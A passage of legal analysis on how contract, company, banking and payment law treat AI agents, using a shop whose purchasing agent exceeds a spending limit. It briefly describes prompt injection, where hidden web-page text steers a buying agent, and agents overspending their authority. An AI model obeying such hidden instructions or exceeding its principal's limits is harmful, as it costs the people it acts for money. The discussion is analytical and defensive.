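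A court would probably begin by treating the order as the shop's own act. The shop could object that it used the AI agent only for orders up to $10,000, so a larger order was not its act. This argument is weak against a seller who could not see the limit, because the shop chose the tool and could have blocked larger orders.

**If the seller did not know about the limit**, the shop is probably bound. Courts generally judge agreement by what each side's conduct would reasonably convey to the other, and the seller received what looked like an ordinary order. The shop is unlikely to escape the contract by arguing mistake, because its wrong assumption that the software would stay within the limit resembles the customers' assumption in *Quoine* that the exchange would work. The answer could change if the order itself gave the seller reason to know that something was wrong, as it might if a corner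 shop ordered 40 years' supply of light bulbs.

Even if the shop is bound, it may lose less than 60,000 dollars. If it refuses the goods and the seller reasonably resells them for 52,000 dollars, the seller can generally claim the 8,000-dollar difference plus its extra costs.

**If the seller knew about the limit**, the shop is probably not bound. The seller could not reasonably believe that the shop had agreed to spend 60,000 dollars, so apparent authority would also fail. Article 8 would probably give the same result, unless the AI agent had broken the limit before and the shop should have expected it to do so again. The seller would not automatically get a smaller contract for 10,000 dollars, because courts do not normally write a new bargain for the parties. It also could not enforce the contract against the developers, who were not parties to it. But if the shop kept the goods, it would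 have to pay for them.

It may be unclear whether a seller "knew" of a limit that only its software received. Under section 15 of UETA, a company can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it. A limit sent with the order in a form that the seller's system can process would therefore count as received. Receipt is not quite the same as knowledge, but the seller would find it much harder to claim that it had no reason to know of the limit. Signed payment mandates, covered in a later section, are one way to send such a limit.

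**If the seller's own AI agent manipulated the order**, the shop has a good chance of canceling the contract. Suppose the seller's agent falsely claimed that a product was about to be discontinued, and the shop's agent bought a five-year supply as a result. The seller's agent is the seller's tool, so the false statement counts as the seller's. American contract law generally lets a party cancel a contract that it made because of an important false statement, even if the other side did not mean to deceive. The shop would still have to show that it was justified in relying on the statement.

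Hidden instructions are a less familiar problem. The seller's agent might add text to a product page that human visitors cannot see but that causes the shop's agent to order a larger quantity. Even if the text contains no false statement, the shop could argue that the seller caused the mistake and cannot benefit from it. The seller might reply, relying on the programmer test in *Quoine*, that its programmers only told the agent to increase sales and never thought of this method. That reply should fail, because accepting it would let a company profit from manipulation as long as its staff did not know how its AI agent was making sales.

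The shop's position is worse if an outsider planted the hidden text and the seller knew nothing about it. The majority in *Quoine* considered a similar situation, in which one person's lie leads another to accept an innocent third party's offer, and held that the lie does not undo the contract. The shop would then probably owe the seller and have to try to recover its loss from the outsider.

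## Can an AI agent run a company with no human in charge?

An AI agent is not a legal person, but a company is. If the shop could put its purchasing agent inside a separate company, that company would owe the 60,000 dollars, and the shop might lose only the money it had put into the company. An owner can already get close to this by forming an ordinary company and letting software make the daily decisions. The harder question is whether the company must still have a human involved, as an owner, a director or at least a contact. Argentina's government and a committee in Delaware both proposed rules on this in 2026.

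### What a company adds

Limited liability stops a company's creditors from taking the owner's house. A less familiar rule stops the owner's creditors from taking the company's assets. If the owner defaults on a personal loan, the lender can seize the owner's shares but not the company's inventory. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) calls this rule entity shielding and argues that it would be very hard to achieve without company law. A firm can ask each of its lenders not to pursue the owner's assets, but an owner could hardly persuade every personal creditor not to pursue the firm's.

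If the shop puts 50,000 dollars into a separate company for its purchasing agent, sellers have first claim on that money, whatever else the shop owes.

Limited liability protects an owner from the company's debts but not from liability for the owner's own wrongs, so a shop that carelessly gave the agent access to a supplier's database could still be liable for the damage. Courts can also "pierce the veil", which means ignoring the separation between company and owner, usually because the owner used the company for fraud or treated its money as their own.

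A company also has people whom the authorities can find. A Delaware corporation must have at least one director, and every director must be human. The limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible American form, has fewer such rules. Its owners, called members, can run it themselves or appoint managers, and they set most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

### Bayern's company without members

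Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, used this flexibility to design a company that has no humans in it at all. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) sets out the method, which works roughly like this:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
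3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue to exist without members.
4. The member transfers money and other property to the company and then withdraws.

The result would be a company that owns property, makes contracts and has to follow the software's decisions, even though the software never becomes a legal person.

Step 3 is the contested step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But an operating agreement can change most of the act's rules, and the 90-day rule is not among the listed exceptions. Bayern concludes that an agreement can override it. If a state required members, Bayern suggests setting up two LLCs, each the only member of the other.

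*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) mentions a 2023 *Science* essay, co-written by Nay, which argues that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company without a human. This is a weaker claim than saying the law allows it.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks Bayern has misread the statutes. He reads the 90 days as time for a company to find a new member, for example after its only member has died, and thinks legislatures never meant to let it continue indefinitely without one. The route looks weaker still in Delaware, whose statute defines an LLC as having one or more members. An operating agreement is normally a bargain that members can enforce, so once the last member has left, it is also unclear who could go to court if the software stopped following the agreement.

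Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that LLC statutes give founders wide freedom by design and that courts generally enforce them as written. No court appears to have ruled on such a company. If someone were injured and the company had no member to question, a judge would have good reason to adopt Scherer's reading or look for a way to hold the founder liable, so anyone who used Bayern's route to escape liability would be taking a considerable risk.

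### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that Bayern's route works and found it alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicts that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human for the police to arrest is a particular advantage. A company would also give the software a legal identity, so its trading partners might never learn that no human was in control.

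LoPucki doubts that governments could prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. American states do not know who controls most of the companies they register. A company can also move to another state or country if the rules become stricter, and governments that compete for registration fees have little reason to tighten their rules.

A human owner who signs whatever the software produces would create much the same problem as a company without members, so the warning does not depend on whether such a company can exist. But criminals can already hide behind shell companies with paid frontmen, so the added danger depends on how much cheaper the software is than a frontman, or how much more reliably it follows instructions.

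LoPucki's point about competition has held up well. Delaware collects over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from more than two million companies, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the state's AI programme. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, later told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

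### Decentralized autonomous organizations

Some groups have already tried to do business through software without forming a company. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which does not need AI, runs through code on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. People who hold its digital tokens can usually vote on changes, and the code carries out the results.

In 2021 the founders of a crypto trading service transferred control of it from their LLC to a group that became the Ooki DAO. They told users that this would protect the service from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, sued the DAO anyway. A federal court in California held that it was an unincorporated association, a group that the law can treat as a person even though it never registered. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542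 and shut down its website.

Operating without a company can also expose the participants to personal liability. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), theft victims sued people involved in the same service. Another federal judge let the claim proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership, which would make each partner liable for its debts.

In 2024, Wyoming offered DAOs a way to avoid this. Its Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act gives a qualifying group legal personality and protects members from the group's debts. The group needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose, so an AI agent operating alone can't use the act.

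### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul Argentina's 1972 companies law. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, describes two new options that press reports often treat as one. An automated company does business through algorithms or AI agents, needs no employees, and must include the word "Automated" in its name. The Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company is a separate form for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs).

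Having no employees is not unusual, since many holding companies have none. It matters more who manages the company. For decentralized companies, articles 258 to 265 of the bill give a fairly conventional answer:

- Article 260 requires human administrators, whose names must go on the public register.
- Under articles 259 and 261, members hold tokens instead of ordinary shares, and the founding document must explain how the software restricts them to people with verified identities.
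- Article 263 allows digital accounts if they are publicly verifiable and make it possible to reconstruct the company's finances later.
- Article 265 dissolves the company if, for example, its main software becomes permanently unusable.

The company's own assets pay for its debts and for harm its software causes. Administrators are liable for intentional harm, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law or the company's rules. The promoter, who signs the founding document and starts the company, has unlimited liability for obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). The article adds that critics doubt this would be much protection once the software makes decisions that nobody fully understands. A simpler problem is that the promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered,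 so a supplier whose database the software damages a year later cannot rely on it.

The original rules for automated companies were less clear. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the bill did not require a responsible human. But a legal analysis cited by The Next Web found that a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for what it does. Both accounts could be right, because a rule that makes human directors answer for their software does not require a company to have human directors. Registries might have struggled to add such a requirement, since the bill, according to Marval, prevents them from adding restrictions or conditions.

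### Milei and Harari

Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, which dominated Dutch trade in Asia in the 17th century. In response, according to The Next Web, the historian Yuval Noah Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built in Jayakarta's place. The main objection was that company law depends on identifiable humans who answer for a company's decisions, and nobody can send an AI to prison.

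Milei replied on 18 June 2026 in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He argued that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, it is even more important to know which assets a victim can claim, and legal personality identifies them. He would rather have a claim against an AI company's assets than no protection at all. He also argued that companies run by humans cheat too, yet nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. In his view, the Dutch East India Company was dangerous because the Dutch state had given it an army and the power to make treaties.

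The answer about the Dutch East India Company is persuasive, since the bill doesn't give any company an army. The argument about assets is weaker. Legal personality lets a company own assets but doesn't provide any, and a victim who cannot sue a company may still be able to recover money from someone else. If the shop runs the purchasing agent itself, the supplier can try to recover from everything the shop owns. If a separate company runs the agent, the supplier could have fewer assets to claim against. Milei's argument works better for software with no traceable owner, though such software is the least likely to register. The Enron example doesn't support his case much either, because American prosecutors sent several of the company's executives to prison.

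Milei also saw a contradiction in Harari's position. Harari had argued that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. Milei replied that, if so, AI-run companies should be more careful than human executives, who risk only prison. But an AI that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might break the law. Bankruptcy also doesn't have to end the software, since its owner can run a copy in a new company.

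### What the Argentine Senate has done

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the bill, defended it before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June. Critics raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs, and the meeting ended without a committee report (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The committee took the bill up again on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

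On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. She first said that humans would be responsible, then described a management body that includes at least one juristic person qualified to control automated systems. iProfesional took this to mean that either a human or a company could fill the role, and noted that the wording was not final.

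If a company can be the responsible person, one automated company might fill that role for another, and a claimant could follow the chain without reaching a human. The bill makes such chains easier to build because it allows one single-owner company to own another.

A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, Argentina's lower house, would close this gap. *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would require every automated company to have a responsible human living in the country. That person would answer for the lawful operation of the software and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, administrators and owners who had tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. This would give them a strong reason to keep the post filled,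 but they may struggle to do so because few people will want to answer personally for software they cannot predict.

iProfesional reported that the full Senate would not debate the government's bill before the second week of September. On 29 August the governing party was still negotiating changes to win votes, according to Beraza (2026), in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*. It is unclear whether the Senate has voted since then.

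### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal is more cautious. The draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create a new form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent would manage it, but only inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which firms test new products under supervision and are exempt from some rules.

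Each AIC has exactly one member. The draft's company chapter says the member can be a human or a Delaware company, but only entities can apply to the sandbox, so an individual would have to form another company first. The member must name a human representative. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. These two rules exclude both versions of Bayern's design.

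A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice decides which applicants to admit. Applicants must describe the risks to the public, prove they have enough capital, and swear they can shut the AI agent down. The committee can exempt them from particular state rules if the agency in charge agrees, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. An AIC cannot be a bank, and it can test its product only with organisations, which seems to rule out selling directly to consumers.

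Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who is behind it, when the test will end, where to complain, that the member has a liability shield and that Delaware does not endorse the product. The AI agent must document every action in a signed record, and the member must keep the AIC's business records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox.

The draft makes the AI agent an "agent of the AIC", although the Restatement allows only legal persons to be legal agents. It also addresses the problem of knowledge that *Quoine* left open, by presuming that the AIC knows any fact that its AI agent holds or can derive from its training. It further presumes that the agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. The presumption of knowledge could cover an enormous range of facts if the agent's model has learned from much of the internet.

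The Secretary of State can suspend an AIC immediately and order it dissolved on reasonable grounds, such as a suspected violation of the law or activity outside its stated purpose. The member can appeal to the committee but not to a court. Each test can last up to 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it starts, and the act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it.

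As of 30 June 2026, nobody had introduced the bill. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who worked on the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a legal home in the United States, AI-run businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez's office would run the sandbox, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership developing it.

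### Would Delaware's liability shield hold?

The main attraction for companies is the liability shield, which John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, compared to the protection that any LLC gives its owners. But Ann Lipton, a law professor, questions whether the shield would work as intended (Jenkins, 2026, *Alternative Entities*). The draft's text gives several reasons for doubt.

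The clearest problem is the rule on capital. An AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. Suppose the shop forms an AIC for its purchasing agent with 50,000 dollars in cash, and the minimum is 25,000. The agent then damages the supplier's database, and a court orders the AIC to pay 1 million dollars. The AIC would need more than 1,025,000 dollars in assets. The draft requires the member to add whatever capital is necessary, and creditors can enforce that duty. On a literal reading, the member owes more than 975,000 dollars.

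Another provision protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which provision prevails. If the duty to add capital prevails, the member has very little protection against large claims. Otherwise, the supplier may recover only what is left in the AIC.

The member can also lose the shield if the AIC was not adequately capitalised when the harm occurred, because a claimant can then argue that it was merely the member's instrument or legal agent. Even if the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable for using it to commit fraud or a willful violation of the law. The draft counts a violation as "willful" even if the violator did not know that the law prohibited the conduct but should have known. The member is also liable for letting the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated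 purpose.

As with any company, the liability shield does not cover the member's own carelessness in setting up the agent. Nothing in the draft protects the two developers either.

The shop might do better on the 60,000-dollar order, because the draft treats outsiders as knowing everything in an AIC's public filings, including its statement of purpose. If that statement limited the AIC to orders of up to 10,000 dollars, the seller would be treated as knowing the limit and probably could not enforce the larger order. But the statement must describe the nature, purpose and scope of the business, and it is uncertain whether a spending limit can be part of that.

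### Who must be human, and who pays

| | Argentina's government bill | Delaware's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be human | Administrators of a decentralized company. Automated companies would need a responsible person, who might be another company. | The member's representative. The member itself would be a company or other entity. |
| Who pays first | The company | The AIC |
| Who else may have to pay | The promoter, for obligations before registration. Administrators of a decentralized company, for their own wrongdoing. | The member, for missing capital, fraud, willful violations of the law, or business it should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. |

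Delaware's draft gives an injured supplier more to claim against, because it requires capital from the start and makes the member responsible for maintaining it. But the member's representative is only a contact and does not have to pay anything. Two companies with limited liability, the AIC and its member, stand between the supplier and the human owners. The committee checks the member's finances at the time of application, but the draft does not require the member to keep a minimum amount of money afterwards. If the member runs out of money, its duty to add capital to the AIC is worth very little to the supplier.

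## How do banks, payment networks and markets classify an AI agent?

A company that an AI agent manages still needs a bank account, and the bank has to identify the people who own or control the company before it opens one. Financial rules mostly concern who owns the money, who gave the order and who covers a loss.

### Who can be a bank's customer

US anti-money-laundering rules require banks to run a customer identification program. Under eCFR's *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth for an individual. It must then verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, for example by checking an individual's passport or a company's certified articles of incorporation.

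An AI agent cannot be the customer, because a customer is a "person" that opens a new account, and software does not meet the eCFR's definition of "person". That definition lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts and other groups, and ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities".

The rules also say who the customer is when an individual opens an account for a child, or for a civic club that is not a legal person. Neither can be the customer, so the individual is, according to the text that BankersOnline reproduces. Someone who opened an account for an AI agent would likewise be the customer.

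The banking rules define "person" openly enough that, if a legislature made AI agents legal persons, they would apparently be eligible to become customers without any change to those rules. A bank would still need an agent's address, taxpayer number and some proof that it exists, and no public office now issues taxpayer numbers or proof of existence to software.

### The people behind a company's account

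When the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners. eCFR's *§ 1010.230 Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* applies two tests. The ownership test covers every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company. The control test requires the bank to identify one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company. A company with five equal owners has nobody to name under the ownership test but must still name someone under the control test.

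Even if company law allows Bayern's company without members to exist, it has no human to name under the control test, so a bank that follows the rule could not open an account for it. Ownership is easier to establish for Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company, since the humans who own its member count as indirect owners. Control is less clear, because an AI agent would manage the company. The obvious person to name is the member's human representative, who may have no control over the company.

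In February 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, reduced how often banks must make these checks. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) lets banks check a company's owners only when it opens its first account with them, instead of every time it opens another. They must check again if they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or if their own risk procedures call for it. A company could therefore open an account under human management, hand control to an AI agent, and open more accounts without naming a controlling individual again, as long as nothing required the bank to check again.

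In August 2026 the Treasury also permanently ended a separate requirement that US companies report their owners to the government (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). State attorneys general are challenging that decision, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. For now, the bank's own check is one of the few times a US company has to identify the people behind it.

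Software can also avoid banks. A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet and receive money in it without identifying anybody. Identity checks usually begin when someone tries to exchange the cryptocurrency for dollars through a regulated business.

### Legal Entity Identifiers

Banks and regulators also use the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code, to recognise the same company across countries and databases. Governments promoted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to work out which firms were exposed to the failed bank Lehman Brothers. Each code links to a public record of the company's official name, address and registration, and often its parent companies. In the EU, an investment firm generally cannot carry out a reportable trade for a company that has no LEI.

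An AI agent cannot get a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), because it is not a legal entity. A company set up to run an AI agent can get one, but the code identifies only the company.

A newer version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), adds digital signatures. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the system, approves issuers, which check companies and give them signed credentials. People who act for a company can then receive credentials that state their roles. A supplier that gets an invoice signed by a company's finance director can check the chain of signatures back to the foundation. A company could extend the chain by signing a statement that a particular AI agent acts for it. The supplier would then know which company to pursue, but not whether that company could pay.

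### Trading algorithms

For decades, financial markets have dealt with software that makes its own decisions. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. An AI agent that chooses and places trades fits this definition.

EU rules require the record of an order to identify the person or algorithm within the investment firm that was responsible for the investment decision. If it was an algorithm, the firm enters an identifier of its own choosing. The firm must use a unique identifier for each set of code or trading strategy, and use it consistently. An investigator who suspects market manipulation can use the identifier to find every order from the same algorithm.

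The duties fall on the firm, not the algorithm, even though the record uses the word "responsible". The firm must test the algorithm before using it, have a designated person approve its deployment, and monitor its trading in real time. It must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all the firm's outstanding orders.

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers, registers the people responsible for trading software. Anyone at a brokerage who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares must pass an exam and register as a securities trader. The people who supervise that work day to day must do the same.

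The firm also bears the losses. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty for inadequate controls, without anyone needing to decide whether the software had authority to trade.

Banks, payment networks and markets generally label the machine but assign the duty to a human or a firm. This works for trading algorithms because each one reaches the market through a regulated firm, which has capital, a licence it could lose and staff whom a regulator can question. A consumer's shopping agent may not operate through such a firm.

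Rules for regulated firms are also hard to apply to AI agents. If an outside developer updates the model that an agent relies on, the agent may trade differently even though the firm has not changed its own software. It is unclear when such an update creates a new algorithm that needs a new identification code and new tests. FINRA's registration rule covers people associated with a brokerage, so it would not normally cover the outside developer's engineers. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warned brokers that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give them, but it did not create a separate category for them.

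### When a consumer's AI agent overspends

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect US consumers from unauthorized payments out of their bank accounts. If a thief uses a stolen debit card and the owner reports the loss within two business days, the owner loses at most $50. The limit rises if the owner waits longer.

Suppose a consumer gives an AI agent a debit card and tells it to spend up to $100 on headphones, but the agent spends $600. Is this an unauthorized transfer?

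The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that meets all of these conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

A "person" is a natural person or an organization, so the AI agent cannot satisfy the first condition. The bank can argue that the consumer made the payment, using the software as a tool. The consumer might answer that the company running the agent initiated it, and that a company is a person. But the definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access. According to the official commentary, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. The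 consumer therefore seems to bear the loss under either argument.

The choice between these views matters after something has gone wrong, because the exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. If the company running the agent is the "person", telling the bank should protect the consumer from the agent's later payments. If the agent is just a tool, that protection is less certain.

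Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) also concludes that Regulation E presumes that a transfer is authorized when the consumer has supplied the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E liability* (2026) warns that banks could end up paying for agents' mistakes, because the "errors" they must correct include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones. That reading seems too broad when the mistake was in the order and the bank sent exactly the amount the seller requested.

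Credit cards come under different rules, which cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. They treat a payment as authorized if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders can also dispute a charge if the seller did not deliver the goods as agreed, but this is little help if the seller delivered what the agent ordered.

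The usual protection should still apply if a criminal steals the card details from the company that runs the agent and uses them, because the criminal has no authority and the consumer never gave the criminal the card. The outcome is less clear if the criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. The criminal caused the payment but never had the card, and a bank could argue that the consumer's own tool initiated it.

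None of this protects the shop in the purchasing example, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. For many business transfers, state commercial law lets a bank treat a payment order as the customer's own if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that it and the customer had agreed on. An AI agent that uses the shop's real credentials will normally pass that procedure.

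### Banks' new terms

In late 2026 several large US banks added terms about AI agents to their customer agreements. Wells Fargo's new section took effect on 24 November and covers about 70 million digital customers, according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Under that section, anything an AI agent submits is "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Citibank makes the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Some banks have gone further and blocked AI agents from customer accounts. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley.

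A bank's terms cannot take away rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers. Wells Fargo's clause probably changes little when an agent merely overspends, since Regulation E already seems to leave that loss with the consumer. Citibank's clause is more open to legal challenge, because it conflicts with the Act's basic protection against theft if it makes consumers pay for transfers by a thief who stole their login details from an AI agent.

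Banks are understandably concerned that they cannot see what a customer told an agent to do. But they also have a commercial interest. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that they are building their own AI assistants while tightening the terms for everyone else's. Consumers may be safer with a bank's own assistant, because a wrong transfer by the bank's software looks much more like the bank's error.

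Regulators are reportedly examining whether the banks' liability terms are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). A new federal rule looks less likely. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) urged the CFPB to update Regulation E so that consumers can dispute an agent's purchases, but the bureau's July 2026 agenda was overwhelmingly about revising or rescinding existing rules (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB releases semiannual regulatory agenda*, 2026). In New York, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of the state's financial regulator, said in June that the agency wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026).

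### A signed payment mandate, step by step

A bank may see what an AI agent spent but not what the customer authorized. Bankers discussed this problem at an industry conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Payment companies are trying to solve it with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has approved.

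Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. More than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for what it may pay. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

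If the shop wanted its agent to buy stock without asking each time, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that reflect the shop's instructions, including the limit of 10,000 dollars.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a secure approval screen, shows the limits to someone at the shop, who approves and signs them. This screen must run on conventional code, not on a language model. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them, and should expire as soon as practical.
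3. The agent chooses the goods, and the seller sends back a signed checkout with the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key. A hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, ties them to the seller's checkout.
5. The seller checks the closed Checkout Mandate against the shop's limits. The credential provider, which holds the shop's payment details, does the same with the Payment Mandate before it releases a payment credential.
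6. The seller's payment processor confirms that the credential is meant for this checkout and takes the payment. The parties receive signed receipts, which they can later use as evidence in a dispute.

The $60,000 order should fail at step 5. The specification requires conventional code to make this check, so the agent cannot get the order approved by persuasion. AP2 treats any agent built on a language model as a potential attacker, which is sensible because hidden text on a web page can change an agent's behaviour.

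The process is simpler when a person is available to approve the final purchase, because that person sees the actual items and price and signs the closed mandates directly.

A mandate can also help the seller in a contract dispute, but only if the seller can see the spending limit in it. The seller checks the Checkout Mandate, while the Payment Mandate goes to the firms that handle the money. If the limit appears only in the Payment Mandate, the seller may never receive it.

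AP2 has other gaps. The agent drafts the mandates, so a hurried user may sign limits that don't match the original request. AP2 also lets the parties rely on a signature from an approved agent provider instead of the user's, which is weaker evidence of what the user wanted. And an agent must not reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, but the agent itself is responsible for following this rule. If it broke the rule and sent two orders for 9,000 dollars to different sellers, each order would look valid by itself, and someone who could see both payments would have to catch the violation.

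AP2 does not cover how disputes are handled. It can produce good evidence of whether an agent exceeded a limit, but the law and the card networks' rules still determine who pays.

### Visa, Mastercard and "know your agent" checks

All four global card networks have launched frameworks for AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its request when it arrives at a seller's website, and the seller checks the signature against a list of keys belonging to agents that Visa has approved. The signature also indicates whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. This helps sellers admit shopping agents while still blocking other automated traffic.

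Mastercard's Agent Pay relies more on the payment credential to control the agent. Mastercard registers the agent and issues a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within the limits the cardholder has agreed to. A stolen token should be much less useful than a stolen card number.

People in the industry call such checks "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. They typically cover who built the agent, whom it acts for and what it may do. The comparison is a little misleading, because a customer check identifies the person who owes the money, whereas an agent check identifies software and then has to link it to such a person. No general rule in the US requires these checks, so their content depends on each network's contracts. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, Visa added duties for agent platforms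 on 24 October 2026 but no separate rules for disputes over agents' purchases.

### Payment rules in the UK and the EU

European law creates a more immediate difficulty because it regulates how a payer approves a payment. Payment firms in the UK and the EU must apply strong customer authentication when a user starts an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). This normally means at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone or fingerprint. For most online payments, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee.

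A user who approves the final basket can meet these requirements, but one who signs an open mandate before the agent has found a seller or a price may not. Pinsent Masons considers the requirements poorly suited to agents that make several payments on a consumer's behalf, and expects new rules on consent and liability.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in March 2026 that it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments". Payment Expert (2026) saw this as a notable step beyond the FCA's usual policy of applying existing rules to new technology. The Treasury then asked about authentication and liability for AI agents' payments in a consultation that closed on 6 October, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*.

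The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Chargeflow reports that Article 26 covers consumer contracts concluded by AI agents. It would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control their agents, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council. If it does, a company whose shopping agent favours sellers that pay commission would have to disclose the conflict, even if no one could show that the company was the consumer's legal agent.

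## How do computer security and computer-access law classify an AI agent?

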